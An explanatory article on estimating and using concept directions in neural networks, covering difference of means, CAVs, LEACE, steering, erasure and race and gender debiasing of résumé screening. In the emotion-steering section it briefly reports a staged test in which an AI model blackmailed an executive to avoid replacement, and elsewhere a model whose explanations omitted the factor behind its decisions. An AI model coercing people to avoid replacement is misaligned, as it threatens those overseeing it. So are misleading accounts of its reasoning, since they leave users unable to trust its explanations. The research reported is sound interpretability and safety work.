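# Debiasing and steering AI models with learned concept directions, and the problem of unstable directions

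## Concept directions and how they are used

A neural network passes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The list computed at a given layer for a given input is called an activation. Researchers have found that some human concepts, such as gender, sentiment or truthfulness, correspond roughly to directions in activation space. A concept direction is a vector in this space that researchers use to represent one concept.

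Concept directions let researchers change a trained model without retraining it. A researcher estimates a concept's direction from examples, then subtracts it from the model's activations to reduce a bias or adds it to change the model's behaviour. The method's weakness is that the estimated direction can change with the examples, procedure or context, and it is hard to tell when the difference matters.

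### Activations and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how each layer then rewrites every token's vector, mixing in information from the other tokens, and how the last layer's vector yields a probability for every possible next token. The vector usually keeps the same number of entries throughout, often more than a thousand. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in every text, but a few layers later its vector differs between a sentence about rivers and one about mortgages. Early layers tend to hold grammar and local word meaning, and later ones more abstract content, so anyone looking for a concept also has to choose a layer.

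*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes these lists of raw numbers as opaque to a human reader. Geometry makes them easier to handle. A list of three numbers is a point in ordinary space, and a list of 4,000 is a point in 4,000-dimensional space, where the same formulas give lengths and angles.

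A famous early sign that concepts line up with directions came from word vectors. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". The step from male to female is about the same wherever it starts. The linear representation hypothesis extends this observation to the activations inside a network. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as a sum:

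h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here h is the activation, each a is the fixed vector of one concept, and each z is the strength of that concept in the input. If the formula held exactly for every concept, someone who knew a concept's vector could turn that concept up or down without changing the others.

The hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions holds only for some concepts, and only approximately. Braun distinguishes a weak version, that some concepts lie approximately along a direction, from a strong version, that all or nearly all do. Braun judges the strong version almost certainly false for today's usual kind of language model. The weak version has considerable evidence. Researchers have repeatedly used simple classifiers to find single vectors that predict sentiment, gender or truthfulness, and pushing activations along those vectors changes the corresponding behaviour.

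There are exceptions, though. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers, then found that answers about a conversation's topic swapped sides as the conversation went on. Hewitt (2026) makes the most direct challenge in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, training one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is applied. Intervening on a single concept requires much less than the strong hypothesis, because only that concept has to lie close enough to a line, and only in the model and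 kind of text at hand.

### Computing a direction from examples

The usual way to compute a concept direction is the difference of means, which Karvonen and Marks (2025) call the standard method in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. It compares examples of the concept with reference examples that either lack the concept or are chosen at random. The method averages the model's activations over each set and subtracts the reference average from the concept average.

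Suppose a toy network has activations of only three numbers, the concept is positive sentiment, and the inputs are six film reviews.

| | Positive reviews | Neutral reviews (reference) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 1) |
| Second | (2, 3, 3) | (0, 3, 3) |
| Third | (3, 2, 4) | (2, 1, 2) |
| Average | (3, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 2) |

The difference of means is (3, 2, 3) − (1, 2, 2) = (2, 0, 1). The middle number varies from review to review but has the same average in both sets, so its difference is 0. Dividing the vector by its length, √5, gives a direction of length one, (0.89, 0, 0.45). Multiplying a new activation by this direction entry by entry and adding the products gives a score for how much of the direction the activation contains. A new review with activation (2, 5, 4) scores 0.89 × 2 + 0 × 5 + 0.45 × 4 = 3.58. The positive average scores 4.02 and the neutral average 1.79,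 so the new review is closer to the positive average.

If a neutral review with the activation (0, 3, 3) were replaced by one with the activation (0, 0, 3), the reference average would be (1, 1, 2) and the direction would be (2, 1, 1). The "sentiment" direction would now include the middle number, even though the network and the positive reviews had not changed.

Another way to find a concept direction is to train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the concept examples from those of the reference examples. The classifier learns a flat boundary between the two groups, and the concept direction is perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the concept examples.

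Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the classifier version for image models and called the result a concept activation vector (CAV). Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, apply the name to any direction that contrasts concept examples with reference examples, including a difference of means. The two methods can produce different directions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that they also produce different kinds of object, because a difference of means is a displacement between activations and a classifier gives a rule for reading them.

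### Comparing two directions

The usual measure of agreement between two directions is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The two sentiment directions above have a cosine similarity of (2×2 + 0×1 + 1×1) / (√5 × √6) = 0.91, which corresponds to an angle of about 24 degrees.

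A given cosine is stronger evidence that two directions are related when the space has more dimensions. If we rotate a d-dimensional space so that the first of two random unit vectors lies along an axis, their cosine is the second vector's entry on that axis. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d and a typical entry has size 1/√d. In three dimensions the typical size is 0.58, so unrelated directions often have a high cosine. In 384 dimensions it is 0.051, which puts a typical pair within about 3 degrees of perpendicular, according to *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026). In 768 dimensions it is 0.036, and over 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.108 and 0.108, according to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026). In 4,096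 dimensions it is 0.016.

Cosines between high-dimensional vectors are easy to misread. If two estimates of a concept direction in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine of 0.3, that is about nineteen times the typical value for random directions, 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Yet the estimates are 73 degrees apart, so they share a component but point in mostly different directions. The random baseline also assumes that every direction is equally likely. Activations may vary much more along some directions than others, in which case even estimates from unrelated data can overlap more than 1/√d suggests.

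Near-perpendicular directions also let a layer hold more concepts than it has numbers. A space of d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k concepts are active in any one text, a layer whose size grows like k² log m is enough to store m concepts and read each with a linear rule. Their construction keeps the overlap between any two concept vectors below ε/k, so k active concepts together disturb the reading of another by at most ε. Because of this overlap, pushing an activation along one concept's direction slightly shifts the readings of others, even when the direction is exactly right.

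### What researchers use the directions for

Kim and colleagues built CAVs to test whether an image classifier relies on a concept that was never among its labels. A user collects pictures of striped things, computes the CAV for "striped", and checks for each zebra picture whether a tiny step along the CAV raises the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV (testing with CAVs) score is the share of zebra pictures for which it does. A score near 1 means that stripes push the network towards "zebra", and a score near 0.5 means they have no consistent influence. Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for zebras, and that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", a bias the network had learned without any gender labels. The method can work with little data. They used 30 pictures per concept from an image search to show that a network associated dumbbells with arms.

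Concept directions can also be used to suppress a bias by changing a model's activations. Karvonen and Marks computed directions for race and gender from a separate synthetic dataset, then neutralised them while language models screened job applicants' résumés. One way to neutralise a direction is removal, which subtracts each activation's component along it. Karvonen and Marks preferred an affine edit, which sets that component to a fixed value, because removal left some models unable to give valid answers. They used the midpoint between the two groups as the fixed value.

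Researchers often use a concept direction as a steering vector, adding it to a language model's activations to change the model's behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, with 1,200 stories per emotion. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the activations for its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then tested the directions by asking the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converting the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Steering also changed the model's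 behaviour in a staged test, where an early version blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement 22% of the time. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that adding the "desperate" direction raised that rate and adding "calm" lowered it.

Language models have begun to build such directions themselves. When given the task of improving a small model's mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, computed a direction for "looping" from them, and used it to edit the small model's weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the edit amounts to steering with a strength that depends on the current activation. The short synthetic texts gave a substantially more effective direction than the small model's own outputs did.

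### Stability and accuracy

Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of pictures produces a CAV, so they compute each concept's CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh batches of random reference pictures. They keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a practitioner who relies on a single run may get a score of 0.7 one time and 0.5 the next, and so conclude first that the concept matters and then that it does not.

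Repeating the estimate in this way measures stability, which is how closely estimates of the same concept direction agree when the examples, random seed or context change. Stability can be expressed as the average cosine between repeated estimates. Wenkmann and Garreau instead sum the variances of each entry across repetitions, so zero means perfect agreement. Their measure also counts changes in the vector's length, which matter if the vector is added unscaled but not if it is first scaled to length one.

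Accuracy is how closely an estimate points along the concept's real direction. Estimates can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. For example, the hull of a steel ship might pull all ten compasses on its deck 20 degrees east of north. Ten compasses on shore with worn bearings might instead scatter up to 20 degrees to either side of north, so that their average is right even though hardly any single needle is.

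Averaging over more examples reduces random error in a concept direction, but it does not remove a bias that the examples share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction learned from photographs of chief executives, pinstripes ranked highest, probably because of the executives' suits and ties. More photographs of executives in suits would only have made that direction more repeatable, and a significance test across runs would not have caught the problem, since the suits appear in every run. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion directions also responded to features of the text unrelated to emotion. They subtracted the main patterns of variation found in neutral transcripts, but they still expect some of these confounds to remain.

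Instability limits accuracy. If two estimates of a concept's direction are 60 degrees apart, at least one of them must be 30 degrees or more from the true direction. Estimates can also agree with each other and still be far from the true direction. Agreement is much easier to check than accuracy, because it takes only more computation, whereas checking accuracy requires knowing the true direction, which nobody knows for an ordinary trained model. This is partly why Wenkmann and Garreau analyze only stability.

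Debiasing and steering aim to change a model's behaviour, so neither property is a goal in itself. A crude direction might produce that change when a very repeatable one does not. What must be true of the estimated direction for an intervention to work?

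## How adding, removing and resetting a direction work, and what an error in it does

Researchers commonly add, remove or reset a concept direction. The same error in the direction harms some of these operations much more than others, so how accurate it has to be depends on how it is used.

### The three operations

Let h be an activation and u a concept direction of length one. Their dot product, u·h, is the score from the film-review example, and it measures how far h extends along u.

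| Operation | New activation | New score | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + αu | u·h + α | Push the model towards a behaviour, or away from it if α is negative |
| Removal | h − (u·h)u | 0 | Keep later layers from using the concept |
| Affine edit | h − (u·h)u + bu | b | The same, but with the score at a typical value |

The researcher chooses the strength α. In the affine edit, b is a constant, often the midpoint between the two groups' average scores.

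The sentiment direction was (0.89, 0, 0.45), and the new review had the activation (2, 5, 4) and a score of 3.58. Adding the direction with α = 2 gives (3.79, 5, 4.89), and removing it gives (−1.2, 5, 2.4). The positive and neutral reviews had average scores of 4.02 and 1.79, so b, the midpoint, is 2.91. The affine edit then gives (1.4, 5, 3.7).

Addition shifts every activation by the same vector, so it preserves the differences between inputs. A classifier that could tell positive reviews from neutral ones before the shift can still do so once its threshold is adjusted. Subtracting a "gender" vector from every activation therefore does not hide gender. Removal and the affine edit hide some information because they give every input the same score along the direction.

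*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) combines resetting and adding. It resets the score to its average on examples without the behaviour, then adds α times the full difference of means. Setting α to 0 gives every input the average score of examples without the behaviour, and setting it to 1 gives the average score of examples with it. With addition alone, the final score also depends on how much of the behaviour the input already contained. For race or gender, neither group is a natural baseline, so the midpoint between the two groups' averages is a more sensible choice.

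### Why zero is not neutral

Removal treats a score of zero as the absence of the concept. Marshall and colleagues argue that this has no justification in general, because networks typically show some level of most behaviours and typical activations often lie far from the origin. The neutral film reviews, for example, had an average score of 1.79. Removal also gave the new review a first entry of −1.2, outside the range of 0 to 4 found in the six original reviews. Later layers then have to process an activation unlike those they were trained on.

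Removing a direction disables some models but not others. When Marshall and colleagues applied removal to Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model, it produced strings of meaningless characters, while their affine edit left its text readable. Karvonen and Marks found that removal disabled the Gemma-3 models, possibly because their activation vectors are exceptionally long, while Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B kept working. With the affine edit, Gemma-3 27B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3% to 76.2%. Gemma-3 12B's score fell from 73.2% to 69.5%, and the other two models' scores fell by less than half a percentage point.

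Removal and the affine edit give results that differ only by bu, a constant across inputs. A linear classifier can offset this constant by shifting its threshold, so both operations hide the same information from it. The affine edit is gentler only because of where it leaves the activations, and it is just as vulnerable to an error in u.

### The condition for perfect linear erasure

For linear classifiers, a concept is completely removed when none of them can predict it better than a constant guess. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this happens exactly when the groups' mean activations are equal.

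A linear classifier gives each activation h a score w·h + c, and a loss function penalises wrong or unsure scores. The usual losses are convex, so the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. Replacing every activation with its group's mean therefore never raises the average loss. If the groups have the same mean, this replacement makes every input identical, so no linear classifier can have a lower loss on the original activations than the best constant guess. If the means differ, starting from the best constant guess and moving w slightly along the difference lowers the cross-entropy loss.

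For a concept with two groups, the direction to remove is δ, the difference between the group means. Removing it makes the two means equal, which is enough to erase the concept linearly. Removing any other single direction leaves part of δ behind, and Belrose and colleagues show that an affine map erases the concept linearly only if its matrix sends δ to zero. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use the same theorem to connect difference-of-means directions with optimal erasure.

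Many edits send δ to zero, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average. For two groups its formula reduces to

h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. Like plain removal, LEACE subtracts a multiple of δ. It calculates the multiple differently, using Σ to discount variation that has nothing to do with the concept, and it measures from the mean instead of from zero.

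A small example, adapted from Belrose and colleagues, shows the benefit. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and x + z, where x is 1 or −1 at random and z is 1 for one group and −1 for the other. The group means differ only in the second number, so plain removal sets that number to zero, which also destroys its copy of x. LEACE computes z by subtracting the first number from the second, then removes only z, leaving (x, x). Both edits erase the concept linearly, but the mean squared change is 2 for plain removal and 1 for LEACE.

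The choice of erasure method can make a large difference in a real model. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, at every layer of several language models. They fitted the edits one layer at a time, because an edit at one layer changes the activations that reach the next. LEACE raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. A plain projection, which neither adjusts for correlations nor preserves the mean, raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Erasing the same number of random dimensions left the loss at 0.69.

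The theorem does not rule out all linear prediction. Suppose that after an edit everyone in one group scores 0 along some direction, while three quarters of the other group score 1 and the rest score −3. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression returns a constant. Yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 87.5% of a balanced sample correctly, because the error rate is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other.

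Perfect linear erasure can also damage a related concept. He et al. used LEACE to erase information about chest tubes from an image model's representations of chest X-rays. Doctors might share such representations for detecting collapsed lungs. Tubes are a treatment for collapsed lungs, and 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung. The difference of means for "tube" therefore contained much of the difference for "collapsed lung", and erasing it cut a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. A version that equalised the tube means separately among images with and without a collapsed lung kept the AUROC at 0.865, but left in the representation whatever information about tubes the diagnosis implies. He et al. prove that no edit can equalise the means both overall and within each diagnosis if the two labels are correlated and the average activation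 still differs by diagnosis.

### From the fitted examples to new ones

An edit equalises the group means of the examples used to fit it, but the group means of new examples will still differ slightly. If the activations are rescaled to have a variance of 1 in each of d dimensions, an average over n examples has a typical error of about 1/√n in each dimension, and the squared errors add up to about d/n. He et al. show that the squared distance between the group means on new data grows in proportion to d/n. Representations with more dimensions therefore need more examples for the same quality of erasure.

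He and colleagues measured the effect on celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and four image models with 768-dimensional representations. They erased one attribute of each pair with LEACE, fitted on roughly 90,000 photographs. On those photographs, a linear classifier had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The theorem guarantees this score on the fitting data, so it is no evidence that the erasure worked. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model.

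Small neural networks, which can learn nonlinear rules, reached between 0.863 and 0.903 on the same new photographs. Estimation error explains little of this result. Most of the information about the attribute was in a form that equalizing the means does not remove.

### What an angular error does

So far u has been the right direction for the examples at hand. Now suppose that the concept's real direction is c, also of length one, and that u lies at an angle θ from it. We can split u into a part along c and a part along some perpendicular direction v:

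u = cos θ · c + sin θ · v

Adding αu to an activation moves it α cos θ along the concept and α sin θ along v, which is unrelated to the concept. If cos θ is 0.9, steering keeps 90% of its intended effect and also moves the activation 0.44α along v. Steering about 11% harder makes up for the loss but raises the movement along v to 0.48α. How much harm this does depends on what v represents in the model.

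For removal, suppose that h has a component x along c and y along v. Its score along u is x cos θ + y sin θ. Subtracting that much of u leaves

- along c: x sin²θ − y sin θ cos θ
- along v: y cos²θ − x sin θ cos θ

With a cosine of 0.9, removal leaves 19% of the concept's component in place and moves 39% of it into v, with its sign reversed. Together, these two parts form a vector at right angles to u, with sin θ, or 0.44, times the component's original length. If two groups differed only along c, the distance between their means therefore shrinks to 44% of its original value, and a linear classifier can still use that difference. Removal also moves 39% of the activation's component along v into the concept's direction.

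Replacing one of the six film reviews produced a sentiment direction whose cosine with the original was almost exactly 0.9, so an estimate with an error of that size is not unusually bad.

A classifier's accuracy after an edit depends on how much the activations vary around their means. The last column of this table assumes two equally large groups whose means are four standard deviations apart, with activations normally distributed around each mean and equally spread in every direction. Before any edit, the best linear classifier is right 98% of the time.

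| Cosine with the real direction | Angle | Share of an addition that reaches the concept | Share of the group difference left by removal | Best linear classifier after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 8° | 99% | 14% | 61% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 95% | 31% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 90% | 44% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 70% | 71% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 50% | 87% | 96% |

Removal needs a much more accurate direction than addition does. If the direction is off by 8 degrees, addition loses 1% of its effect on the concept, but removal leaves 14% of the group difference in place. For small angles, the loss in addition grows with the square of the angle, while the difference left after removal grows in proportion to the angle. Increasing the strength of removal does not help, because the remaining difference is perpendicular to u and no multiple of u can cancel it.

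Removing further directions can erase what remains of a concept, but it also deletes more of the model's activations. An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, removes the directions it uses, and repeats. Belrose and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds to remove 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional activations. INLP deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category. LEACE needed to delete only 17 dimensions.

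The same geometry explains why the amount of the concept left in new data depends on d/n and not on how strong the concept is. When a concept separates the groups widely, its direction is easier to locate, so the angular error is smaller. But each degree of error leaves more of the concept behind, because there was more to remove, and the two effects cancel.

### Where the concept is written and where the model reads it

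The derivation assumes that a concept has one real direction. But a network could write a concept along one vector and read it along another, much as a difference of means and a linear classifier can give different directions for the same examples. If a later layer reads the concept as w·h plus a constant, adding αu to h changes that reading by α(w·u), as the research group EleutherAI explains in a post on the difference of means. The effect is largest when u points along w, but researchers usually don't know w.

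EleutherAI proves that the difference of means, δ, is the safest choice in that position. The proof assumes only that the model's own linear reading predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess does. The reading's vector w must then have a positive dot product with δ, so adding δ moves the reading the right way. No other direction is guaranteed to do this, because for some possible w it would move the reading the wrong way. The result holds even if the labels are noisy or capture a slightly different concept from the model's own. However, it guarantees only the sign of the effect, which may be tiny. It also applies only to the true difference of means, so a slightly inaccurate estimate loses the guarantee, although it may well work in practice.

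An inaccurate direction can do less damage in removal because the model may read a concept along a different direction from the one it is written along. Before the edit, the group difference δ changes the model's reading by w·δ. After removal along u, it changes the reading by w·δ − (u·δ)(u·w), which is zero if the model reads along u, however far u is from δ. A classifier trained on the edited activations could still recover the concept from the part of δ that is left, but the network itself would not use it.

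Belrose and colleagues found signs of this gap between what a classifier can recover and what a model uses. Previous work had found that linear classifiers predict parts of speech best from BERT's earlier layers. But when Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer at a time, erasing it from layer 11, near the end, worsened BERT's predictions most.

In another experiment, they erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and measured the gap in how well a classifier recognised the professions of women and men. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 with the original classifier, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the erased representations, which improved accuracy by less than a point. Erasure makes the overall means for women and men equal, but the means can still differ within a profession, and a new classifier can use that difference.

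Karvonen and Marks did not meet the condition for perfect erasure, because they divided each entry of the difference of means by that entry's standard deviation. This generally turns the direction away from δ and should leave a linear trace of race and gender. Their edit still removed most of the bias in their hiring test. A trace that a classifier can find is therefore weak evidence that debiasing has failed, and the model's behaviour is the better test. When the goal is to keep an attribute private, the trace matters more than the behaviour, because an outsider can train any classifier on whatever is left.

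### Switching concepts and erasing them nonlinearly

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that plain removal is the same as LEACE when the activations have a mean of zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Real activations rarely meet these conditions, which is why the two methods gave such different results in LLaMA. The paper then examines how to replace one concept with another while changing as little else as possible.

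The simple way to switch one concept for another is to subtract the activation's component along u twice, h − 2(u·h)u, which reflects the activation to the opposite side. This also makes the reverse switch, so a model edited to draw motorcycles instead of horses also draws horses when asked for a motorcycle. MidSteer only changes the source concept into the target. In effect, it estimates how strongly the source concept is present, subtracts that amount of the source's vector and adds the same amount of the target's. If there is no target, the formula reduces to LEACE.

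Gaintseva and colleagues tested the horse-to-motorcycle switch on the image generator SDXL and automatically scored how well each picture matched a word. On requests for horses, reflection, a LEACE-based version of it and MidSteer all did about equally well. On requests for motorcycles, the score for "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to about 53 with either form of reflection but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer. They also switched toxicity to helpfulness in the chat model Llama-2-7B. At the highest strength in their main results, MidSteer lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 without changing measured helpfulness. Reflection at the same strength raised the toxicity score slightly, to 0.380, and badly damaged the model's handling of unrelated concepts.

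MidSteer is optimal only for given averages and covariances, which the researcher has to estimate. Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 examples for the concepts and 50,000 for the general covariance matrix. They warn that poorly estimated directions can cause unintended side effects.

Nonlinear erasure is meant to remove the information about a concept that remains when the means are equal. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train two small networks together. An encoder turns each activation into a new representation, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that representation and the concept's label. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence, linear or not, between the representation and the label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the representation can drop the concept and still keep everything else needed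 to rebuild the activation.

Simai and colleagues prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the representation is fully independent of the label, the representation keeps all the information in the activation except the concept. They assume that the rest of the information is independent of the concept, which they acknowledge is idealised. Gender and profession, for example, are correlated. Training is also not guaranteed to achieve perfect rebuilding or full independence from the label.

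The method still did well in tests. On BERT's representations of biographies, it reduced gender classifiers to about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, while a profession classifier remained 74% accurate. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy was 56% with Obliviator, the best earlier method, or 61% when Obliviator was trained with the profession labels. On representations from a LLaMA model, Simai and colleagues report gender accuracy of about 63% at a comparable setting, so some gender information was still recoverable.

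The decoder can also steer a model. Given a different label, it produces a version of the activation with the concept changed, and the shift depends on the activation instead of following one fixed direction. On the language model Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the toxicity of generated text from 0.163 to 0.074. Adding one fixed direction cut it almost as much, to 0.076, but the text was slightly less fluent and strayed a little further from the prompt.

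Erasing a concept more thoroughly tends to require more data. Plain removal requires two averages, and LEACE also requires a covariance matrix. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a function that removes every trace of a concept if the activations take finitely many values and the researcher knows how often each occurs. The paper notes that this distribution may be hard to estimate from few examples.

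## Removing social bias from language models

Researchers first used a concept direction to remove a social bias from word vectors, which assign each word one fixed vector. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) showed that these vectors tied occupations to gender. The same arithmetic that turns "king" into "queen" also turned "computer programmer" into "homemaker". The researchers estimated a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he", then removed it from words that should be gender-neutral, including job titles.

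Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that this edit hid much of the bias without removing it. After the edit, "nurse" no longer had a female score, but its neighbours were still words such as "receptionist" that carry the same stereotype. A classifier could use these remaining similarities to tell which words had leaned male or female before the edit. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) responded with INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and removes the directions it uses, but does not guarantee that a nonlinear classifier can't recover the bias.

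These methods are awkward to apply to chat models. Karvonen and Marks point out that the methods mostly suited word vectors and models that represent a text as a single vector, and that they need many labels. For a chat model, nobody has race or gender labels for every token of a résumé. Recent work usually uses only one direction per concept and evaluates the edit by the model's subsequent decisions.

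### A hiring test

Karvonen and Marks asked language models whether to interview applicants for information technology jobs. They submitted each of 111 real résumés under different names and pronouns, so any gap in interview rates had to come from race or gender. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs about fairness.

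In this plain setting the instructions seemed to work, and the four open-weight models showed race gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text from its careers page. In some prompts they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of applicants. With the same anti-bias instructions, gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants. Mistral Small 24B's race gap rose from 2 points to 11.

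The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included text from Meta's careers page. Asking for a short explanation before the answer removed the gap, but the top-10% instruction brought it back. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. The explanations did not help reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

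To edit the open-weight models, Karvonen and Marks took race and gender directions from a separate dataset by Tamkin and colleagues (2023). The dataset contains 116 short scenarios, written by a language model, about decisions such as hiring or granting credit. The directions contrast groups of people rather than biased and fair decisions, so the researchers didn't need examples of the bias they wanted to remove. After the affine edit, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5.

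The edit also worked on résumés without names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and an edit based on names removed most of that gap, so the race direction had evidently captured more than the names themselves.

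A simpler remedy is to delete the name. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés and found that all five favoured women. Telling the models to ignore gender did not reduce the bias in any of them, but deleting the name removed nearly all of it. This works when the name is the main clue, but the college test shows that other parts of a résumé can reveal a person's race.

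Besides lowering MMLU scores, the edit changed the share of applicants that each model chose to interview in the realistic setting.

| Model | Change in MMLU score (points) | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

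Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting the bias, but that can't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point race gap by raising the less favoured half of the applicants to the level of the other half adds 6 points to the average rate, and closing an equally large gender gap the same way adds another 6. That makes 12 points, but the rate rose by 13.5. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient towards everyone, an off-target effect that can't be detected by measuring the gap between groups. In the plain setting, no model's interview rate moved by more than 1.8 points.

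### How the edit uses its scaled direction

Karvonen and Marks divide each entry of the difference of means, δ, by that entry's standard deviation, then normalize the result to length one to get the direction u. They compute the score u·h and the midpoint b from the unscaled activations, and they move the activation along u.

A fully scaled edit would divide the activations by the same standard deviations, reset the score in those scaled units, and then multiply back. In the original units, this moves the activation along δ by a distance computed by weighting each entry by δ/σ², where σ is the standard deviation. Unlike the version that Karvonen and Marks used, this edit would make the group means equal, much as LEACE does.

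Suppose, for example, that two groups differ by 2 in each of two entries, so δ = (2, 2). Within each group, the first entry has a standard deviation of 1 and the second of 4. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives (2, 0.5), which scales to the unit vector u = (0.97, 0.24), 31 degrees away from δ. After the edit, the group means still differ by (−0.35, 1.41), about half the original distance. But most of that difference is in the second entry, where it is small compared with the variation within each group. If the entries vary independently and normally, the accuracy of the best linear classifier falls from 85% to 57%.

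The shortcut therefore leaves a trace, but it is faint in this example because scaling concentrates the edit on the entries that separate the groups most clearly. Karvonen and Marks adopted scaling because it reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models' MMLU scores. It also puts less weight on entries with very large values, and these models have unusually large activations.

They apply the edit at every token and every layer, so if a later layer recomputes an applicant's race from other clues, the next edit resets the score. They subtract the race and gender corrections at the same time. Where the two directions overlap, each correction slightly shifts the other score, so neither score is exactly at its midpoint.

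### Why another race edit transferred poorly

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had much less success when they erased race information from two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. According to Karvonen and Marks, the edit removed about half of the bias. It also transferred poorly from one prompt template to another.

Part of the reason may be how Nguyen and Tan found the race information. They used distributed alignment search, a training procedure that looks for a small set of directions whose replacement changes the model's output in a predicted way. This can find the directions that matter for the decision in the training prompt, but the model may use race information along other directions when the prompt is worded differently. Karvonen and Marks used a difference of means, which does not depend on the model's decisions, and averaged over many scenarios, which tends to cancel whatever is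 peculiar to any one of them.

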